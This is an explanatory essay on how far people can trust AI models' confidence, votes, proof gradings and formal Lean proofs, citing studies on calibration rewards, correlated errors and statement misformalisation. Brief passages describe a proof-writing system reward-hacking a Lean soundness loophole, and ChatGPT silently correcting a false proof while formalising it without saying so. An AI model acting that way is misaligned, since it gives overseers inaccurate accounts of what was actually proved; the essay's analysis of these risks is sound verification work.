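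They combined the corrected score with a second test, which *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) also uses. For a rational person, the expected total squared movement of a credence p equals the expected fall in p × (1 − p), a measure of uncertainty. A credence that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and back, twice, has a total squared movement of 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, but its uncertainty has not fallen. A rational person's credence may move like this once by chance, but someone whose squared movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty on average is reacting too strongly.

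The models failed both tests by overreacting, whether the prompt gave the chemical names or hid them. The largest shift came after the first batch, when they largely replaced their background knowledge with a few noisy measurements. This is compatible with the results on entrenchment, because a model may give too much weight to new data when they arrive and still drift towards its first opinion when it has only its own text to read. The two findings come from different models, so they don't show that any single model makes both mistakes.

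*DERELAB* (2026) tests for confirmation bias without inferring beliefs from transcripts. It gives a model pieces of information that, by the rules of a puzzle, strengthen its current answer, weaken it or have no effect. A model shows the bias if it is less accurate on updates that conflict with its answer than on those that agree with it. Because the correct effect of each update is known, a cautious first guess won't be mistaken for bias.

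### Must a limited reasoner obey the rule?

The derivation of the martingale property assumes that a person can list the possible results in advance and has coherent credences in them. Pettigrew's planned updates meet this condition, even though they concern logic. In his truth-table example, the credence in A is 1/4. It will rise to 1 with probability 1/6 or fall to 1/10 with probability 5/6, which averages to 1/4. But Gaifman's thinker has never thought of B, so she has no credence in what she will conclude when she does, and the derivation doesn't constrain that change.

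A second difficulty is that other people can often predict the result of a calculation. A teacher who has the proof of a theorem knows that a competent student will become more confident in the theorem by working through the problem, but the student isn't irrational to start with a confidence of 0.5. So a predictable change in confidence is a mistake only if the reasoner could have predicted it with the information and computing time available at the start.

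By that standard, the regression is a fair test only if the model can know the slope. The prediction takes just one multiplication and one addition, but a model with fixed weights and no memory of other conversations may never have seen a record of how its beliefs usually drift. Its developers can collect such a record and train the model on it. A positive score is therefore better evidence of a flaw in the training than of irrationality in a single chain of thought.

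Satisfying the property is also not enough, because a model that assigns every claim a probability of 0.5 and never changes it would satisfy the property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the property to a model's successive answers to guarantee that the model's beliefs settle at some limit. That limit can still be wrong, so researchers also need to compare the model's confidence with the truth.

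### Stated confidence after long reasoning

The easiest way to learn a model's confidence is to ask for a number. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models' stated confidence matches their accuracy more closely than other models' does. Reasoning models also gave less rounded figures, with only 61.1 per cent being multiples of 5 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent for the others. But on a question set with four levels of difficulty, overconfidence grew as the questions got harder, because confidence fell less than accuracy did.

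Studies conflict on whether longer reasoning makes models overconfident. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) links larger reasoning budgets to overconfidence, and notes that a stated probability may reflect how fluent the preceding text was. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found the opposite on tasks with several correct solutions. Models that wrote short chains of reasoning stayed highly confident as tasks got more complex and they missed more of the solutions, while models that wrote long chains became less confident, as they should have.

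The type of task may explain the difference. Someone looking for every solution keeps finding ones she had missed, which reminds her that there may be more, while someone defending a single answer can write for a long time without coming across an alternative. If so, a model's calibration depends more on what it does with the extra reasoning than on how long it reasons. The two studies also used different models and measures, so the explanation needs a direct test.

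Ordinary reinforcement learning does not reward a model for reporting doubt. It typically scores a right answer 1 and anything else 0. A guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. A wrong answer also scores 0, whether it is stated with certainty or with doubt.

### Paying for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

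1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right

−q² if the answer is wrong

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The reward for correctness is necessary because, with only a penalty for miscalibration, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

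Not every penalty works. If the penalty were the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, an answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn more, at 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets of questions. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight.

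| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for calibrated confidence too | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In the second row, accuracy and calibration error add up to almost exactly 1 in both tests, as they would if the model's stated confidence were close to 100% for every answer. Its calibration error on similar questions fell only because more of its answers were right. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The new reward almost eliminated calibration error on similar questions and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On mathematics problems, a separately trained pair of models had calibration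 errors of 0.26 with the ordinary reward and 0.10 with the new one.

The model in the third row also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating a confidence. This analysis helped, but most of the improvement came from training with the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the new model had an error of 0.09 without any analysis.

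The remaining error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is large. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question outside the model's training domain, its confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1. The model therefore still violates Hacking's addition rule where it can recognize that the answers conflict.

A footnote in their paper raises the puzzle of logical omniscience. Once the model has written its answer, the objective probability that it is right is either 0 or 1, but a predictor with limited information or computing time can still be uncertain. The reward trains a model to express credences between 0 and 1 in mathematical claims, which the standard probability axioms rule out. It averages over many questions, so a confidence of 0.7 is good if 70 per cent of the answers given with that confidence are right.

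A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps this reward and also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often start such training with their stated confidences clustered together, so they rarely try other values and cannot learn which ones earn more reward. Training them first to use a wide range of well-founded values improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that most of a model's errors had low confidence after calibration training. It also found signs that the model already represented its uncertainty internally and that the training mainly taught it to report this uncertainty.

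Most of these methods reward only the confidence a model states after reasoning. *CALIBER* also trains the confidence it states before reasoning, which comes closer to what the martingale property requires. But a model can be calibrated both before and after reasoning and still not score zero, because its final confidence must also be calibrated among questions with the same starting confidence.

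### How often leading models guess

A model that doesn't know a fact can say so or guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this in its test *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50 per cent therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer half of the times it failed to give the right one, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

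In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported the rate as 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's models had guessed far more often until recently. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

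For an onlooker, the more useful figure is how often a model is right when it does answer. One can estimate this from the guessing rate and either accuracy or the test's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The estimates below leave out partial answers.

| Model | Guessing rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Right, when it answers |
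|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | about 79% |

Claude Opus 5.5 showed the most knowledge of the three models, but its answers were the least reliable. The best choice of model depends on how serious a mistake would be. Someone who can check answers quickly may want a model that gives more of them, while someone who can't may prefer one that refuses to answer more often.

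The guessing rate doesn't measure calibration. Suppose a model has a 70 per cent chance of being right on each of 100 questions, estimates that chance correctly, and answers them all. It gets 70 right and 30 wrong. All 30 failures are wrong answers, so its guessing rate is 100 per cent. Yet answering every question was the best choice under a net score that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. If the model reports a confidence of 0.7 each time, it is perfectly calibrated, and a reader who sees that number knows how far to trust each answer.

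## How much agreement, checking and formal proof add

When a perfectly calibrated model reports a confidence of 0.7, it is still wrong three times in ten on average. Someone who needs more certainty can ask it again, ask another model, have a person check the argument, or require a formal proof. Each option in that list requires less trust in the model than the one before.

### Ten answers from the same model

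Models choose their words partly at random, so one question can produce many different chains of thought. In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed sampling several chains and taking the most common final answer. Majority voting of this kind works very well if the chains make their mistakes independently. On a yes-or-no question where each chain is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority answer from 11 chains would be right 75 per cent of the time, and from 101 chains about 98 per cent.

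But all the chains come from the same weights, so a single misconception can produce the same wrong answer in all of them. Suppose a model always labels true claims "true". On 10 per cent of false claims, a misconception makes every chain end in "true". On the other false claims, each chain has an independent 20 per cent chance of ending in "true". A single chain therefore labels 28 per cent of false claims "true", so one answer of "true" has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.28, or about 3.6.

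| Chains that all answer "true" | Likelihood ratio if all errors were independent | Likelihood ratio with the shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 13 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 46 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 581 | just under 10 |
| 10 | about 340,000 | just under 10 |

If there is a 10 per cent chance that every chain will call a false claim true, their agreement can't have a likelihood ratio above 10, however many chains there are. Someone who starts at even odds can therefore reach a credence of only about 0.91. Disagreement can be stronger evidence, and in this example a single "false" would show that the claim is false, because the model never gives that answer to a true claim.

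Agreement is also stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. Two chains that make unrelated errors in a twenty-digit multiplication will almost never reach the same wrong product, whereas two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, found a ceiling of this kind when they had one model, gpt-oss-120b, vote repeatedly on whether mathematical solutions were valid. The share of invalid solutions it rejected rose with more votes at first, then levelled off, however many valid solutions the researchers allowed it to reject by mistake. Extra votes gave a more precise estimate of the model's typical verdict on each solution, but that verdict was sometimes wrong.

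### Different models, similar mistakes

Adding a second model raises the highest possible likelihood ratio if that model has different misconceptions. If it shared half of the first model's misconceptions, both could still accept 5 per cent of false claims, and the maximum ratio would rise from 10 to 20.

Studies of many models have found that their errors overlap a great deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one collection of tests and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and pairs of more accurate models did so more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

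*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model scored 90.5 per cent, so anyone who could identify it would have got more correct answers from it than from the vote.

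Some of this agreement may come from errors in the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong together, which would also make the most accurate models look the most alike. But a faulty answer key would lower the best model's score too, so it does not easily explain why the vote did worse.

### Attempts that the reader never sees

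Voting counts every answer, but often somebody runs a model many times and shows only the best result. Suppose an attempt to argue for a claim has a 50 per cent chance of producing a convincing argument if the claim is true and a 5 per cent chance if it is false. If the model tried once and succeeded, the likelihood ratio is 10 in favour of the claim.

If the system made 20 independent attempts, it almost certainly succeeded at least once if the claim is true, but the chance of at least one success if the claim is false is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The ratio of these two probabilities is only about 1.6, so someone who started at even odds should have a credence of 0.61 rather than 0.91, even though the argument she reads may be the same in both cases.

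| What the onlooker learns | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| The only attempt succeeded | 10 |
| At least one of 20 attempts succeeded | 1.6 |
| Exactly 1 of 20 succeeded | 0.00005 |
| Exactly 4 of 20 succeeded | 0.35 |
| Exactly 5 of 20 succeeded | 6.6 |

Once she knows the full count, one success in 20 attempts is strong evidence against the claim, since a true claim should have produced about ten. Whoever shows her the argument should therefore tell her how many attempts the model made, how many succeeded, what counted as success, and whether anyone asked the model to argue for the opposite conclusion. If she has the full count, it makes no difference whether they planned 20 attempts or stopped at the first success.

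These figures assume that attempts are independent. If all attempts at a given claim succeeded or failed together, 20 attempts would be equivalent to one, and the ratio would be 10 again. Shared misconceptions therefore reduce both the benefit of voting and the harm from hidden attempts.

A model's failure on one problem does not weaken its proof of another, but the number of problems attempted helps a reader choose a starting credence. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 came from about 4,000 attempted problems. Suppose a model can solve 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing false proof for 5 per cent of the rest. It then produces 300 good proofs and 185 bad ones, so 38 per cent of its convincing proofs are wrong. According to Liu, OpenAI had verified only about half of the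 manuscripts at release, and within days three were withdrawn for a sign error and fourteen were revised. These early corrections put a lower limit on the number of manuscripts with mistakes.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, was designed to prevent hidden attempts. Its organisers collect research problems with no published solutions, run the AI systems themselves and allow one attempt at each problem. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes how about 30 experts graded the answers without knowing which system wrote them, and how the organisers published the logs and the referees' reports.

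*From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives the results of that round, in October 2026. ProofCouncil, which combines several companies' models, solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Anthropic's Siege three and Humanize none. Systems could lose marks for wrong answers but not for blank ones. Siege submitted nothing for five of the problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). It was right on three of the five it answered, a rate no better than GPT-6 Astra's, though five answers are too few to tell the systems apart.

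*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the previous round, the four systems together solved seven of the ten problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one system solved it. A reader deciding how far to trust one system needs that system's own count rather than the combined figure.

### Grading proofs written in prose

Counting attempts would matter less if someone could reliably tell good arguments from bad ones, but even experts sometimes fail to do so for proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) cite a figure of about 90.4 per cent for how often human graders agree when they can only pass or fail a competition answer. They planted errors in solutions to Olympiad problems and had two people grade 48 of the solutions from 0 to 7. The two gave the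 same grade 58 per cent of the time and were within a point of each other 85 per cent. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the human grades as well as the two people agreed with each other.

People agree less about what kind of mistake a proof contains. *GTBench* (2026) had experts classify errors in proofs about graphs and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was between 0.52 and 0.57 for two experts, and between 0.48 and 0.64 for an expert and a model. A model that disagrees with a human grader on this task is therefore not necessarily wrong.

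Nie and colleagues measured how many invalid proofs a checker catches when it is allowed to reject at most 5 per cent of valid ones. They used fairly weak models to imitate a checker faced with problems beyond its own ability. In their system, OSVerify, one agent goes through the proof piece by piece and proposes errors, and a second agent judges whether each proposed error is real and serious.

The table shows their results with gpt-oss-120b and the likelihood ratio of a pass, assuming the checker passes 95 per cent of valid solutions.

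| Method | Invalid competition solutions caught | Ratio of a pass | Invalid research-level solutions caught | Ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 16 | 38% | 1.5 | 36% | 1.5 |
| OSVerify | 70% | 3.2 | 58% | 2.3 |
| OSVerify with a trained second agent | 90% | 9.1 | 62% | 2.5 |

On research-level problems, a pass from even the best of these checkers is weak evidence that a solution is valid, but a rejection is much stronger evidence that it is invalid. OSVerify without training rejected 58 per cent of the invalid research-level solutions and at most 5 per cent of the valid ones, so a rejection multiplies the odds that a solution is invalid by more than 11. These estimates are rough because the set has only 35 valid research-level solutions, and the 5 per cent limit allows only one of them to be rejected.

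Many AI systems for mathematics write proofs until their own checker accepts one, which brings back the problem of selection. OSVerify accepted 42 per cent of invalid research-level solutions. If its decisions on different attempts were independent, a system that made five wrong attempts would have a 93 per cent chance of having at least one accepted. A checker's acceptance of a proof is therefore weak evidence unless the reader also knows how many proofs it had already rejected.

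Stronger models are better checkers, but they can still all miss the same error. Liu describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checking with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no errors. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error that affected three places and suggested how to fix it. If each round had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it only once in 4,096 cases. OSVerify also found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived. Liu helped to develop OSVerify and selected these cases, so they show that twelve reviews can all miss an error, but not how often this happens.

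Automated checking of written proofs is getting cheaper. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best inexpensive open models matched leading ones on pass-or-fail grading at 1 to 10 per cent of the cost. The researchers had expected a rule requiring unanimous approval to work best, but neither that rule nor majority voting was clearly better.

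### When checking is easier than finding

In July 2026 a user of Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about maps built from polynomials. Such a map takes each point (x, y, z) to another point by adding and multiplying coordinates. The conjecture was that if the map can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere, so that no two points land in the same place. Terence Tao gives the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

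(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader has to confirm only that the Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from the map's derivatives, equals −2 everywhere and that two different points map to the same place. The nonzero determinant guarantees that the map can be undone near each point. The points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both map to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, so the first coordinate of its image is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The other two coordinates come to 0 in the same way.

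Finding the map was far harder. For an arbitrary map of this degree, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant would all have to be zero, while a polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concluded that a brute-force search was very unlikely to find it. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) date their independent machine-checked verification to 20 July, the day of the announcement.

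A reader who has done the calculation doesn't need to know how reliable Fable is or how many maps it tried first. In the earlier example, the figures of 50 and 5 per cent gave a ratio of 10 because false claims sometimes yielded convincing arguments. Here a false claim cannot yield a map that passes both tests, so unreported failures don't weaken the evidence. The only remaining risk is a mistake in her arithmetic.

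A proof in prose is often harder to check because it leaves things out. Abouzaid and colleagues report that AI solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and rush through the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the result. A referee then has to find the missing argument, which can be as hard as finding the proof. After the project's first round, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that the models had solved perhaps eight of the problems but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*).

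An argument is easier to check once someone says where the mistake is. Nie and colleagues tested the same model on whole research-level solutions and on solutions accompanied by one proposed error. Its scores ranked a bad case below a good one 68% of the time for whole solutions and 90% of the time when an error was proposed. Guessing would give 50%. An onlooker can use this by asking one model for the most serious flaw in another's argument and then judging that objection herself. If the objection fails, she learns less than if it holds, because the model she asked may have missed a worse flaw.

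### What Lean verifies

A formal proof removes the gaps. In Lean, the language most mathematicians now use for formal proofs, the author writes the theorem and the proof as computer code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. Lecture notes from MIT explain that the kernel is the only part anyone has to trust, and call everything else, including code written by a language model, "untrusted search". Even a careless or dishonest model can do no harm by proposing bad steps, because the kernel rejects them.

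Machine checking makes it possible to accept proofs that nobody will ever read. According to Liu, the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines. Someone still has to run the check, which can require a powerful computer. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician recalls trying to compile Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's last theorem, which is about 13 million lines long. The compilation kept running out of memory until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

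The kernel accepts axioms without proof, so anyone allowed to add axioms freely could add the theorem itself and prove it in one line. Lean also has a keyword, "sorry", that marks a missing proof for the author to fill in later. Lean's Comparator tool guards against both. The user gives it the agreed statement, the proposed proof and a list of permitted axioms, which has three entries in the standard example.

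The kernel could also contain a mistake. Xena mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, which is a flaw that could let the kernel accept a proof of something false. Such a bug matters more when AI systems write the proofs, because a system rewarded for getting proofs accepted may try thousands of variations and find a loophole that no mathematician would hit by accident. Comparator can also run a second, separately written kernel. Like a second model, a second kernel helps to the extent that it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Two short programs written to an exact specification are less likely to share mistakes than two models trained on the same internet data.

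### Is it the theorem that was announced?

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what the author meant to prove. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's last theorem. It states that for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

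People would notice that slip, because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. This version required only that the sum of the two primes minus the target be 0, not that the primes add up to the target. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the primes 3 and 3 work for every even number from 6 upwards. For 20, for example, 6 − 20 counts as 0. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, but the statement it proved has almost nothing to do with Goldbach's conjecture.

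Experts can usually spot such slips in a short statement, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. Xena discusses the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 crucial lines. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully, and thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. This reasoning is good when a slip would probably make the theorem false, as a wrongly defined group in a complete list of groups would, but it would be bad for Karazoupis's Goldbach, where the slip made the proof possible.

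A paper's main theorem may be unchecked even if the paper comes with Lean code. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with such code, Xena counted about 38 (13 per cent) where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers.

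Misstatement limits how much evidence a formal proof can provide, and the limit is similar to the one on voting. Suppose that for 2 per cent of false claims, a model gets a proof accepted for a statement that only resembles the claim. The kernel's acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of at most 50 as evidence for the claim. Running more kernels won't raise that limit, but reading the statement to check that it matches the claim will.

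A committee of five experts reviewed OpenAI's proof that a quantum version of Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists in the precise sense mathematicians require. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The committee spent its time on that question. Earlier that month, it had described its work as checking that the definitions match the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had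 not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on, an omission that no proof checker could have detected.

Even when the formal statement is right, the prose that accompanies it may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, together with a false proof. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write this proof in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and the result compiled. They also found milder mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. At one step, OpenAI's paper claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs five. The code establishes the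 theorem, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's methods still has to check the paper's proof.

### Where no proof is possible

Many of the conclusions people want from models cannot be stated formally enough to prove. Nobody can prove today, for example, that a given candidate will win an election next year. A forecast can be checked once the outcome is known, so a forecaster can build a record over many questions. Until then, people judging a forecast have only the forecaster's record, the argument for the forecast and any agreement from other forecasters.

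Agreement between AI models is weak evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasts on 568 questions, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If the errors are equally large, averaging three forecasts removes about 15 per cent of the squared error at a correlation of 0.77 and about 53 per cent at 0.2. Even averaging a hundred models at 0.77 would remove no more than 23 per cent. These were older models, and newer ones may differ more from each other, but more accurate models have been found to share more of their errors, so there is little reason to expect this.

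Policy judgments combine forecasts with values. Suppose a model advises a town to spend its savings on a higher flood barrier. The onlooker can check the model's arithmetic on building costs and have an engineer review the design. The forecast of how often the river will flood can be tested only over decades, so for now she has to rely on the model's record with similar forecasts. She should also ask for the best case against the barrier. The recommendation also depends on how many lives saved in future floods would justify not building a school now. The townspeople have to decide that themselves, because no later event will show whether the model weighed the lives against the school correctly, and if ten models agree, they may just have learned similar values from similar text.
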